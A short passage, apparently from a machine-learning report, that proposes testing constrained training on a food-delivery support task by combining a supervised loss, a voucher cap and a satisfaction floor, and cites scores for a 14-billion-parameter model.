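The food-delivery task would be a good first test of the full combination. A developer could minimise the supervised loss on the 2,000 good conversations while keeping the existing 30 per cent cap on vouchers and adding a floor on average satisfaction. In the hard setting, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.15 after supervised training and 3.05 after constrained reward training, while staying within the voucher cap. A satisfaction floor of about 2.6 would therefore require an improvement over supervised training alone and should still be reachable.
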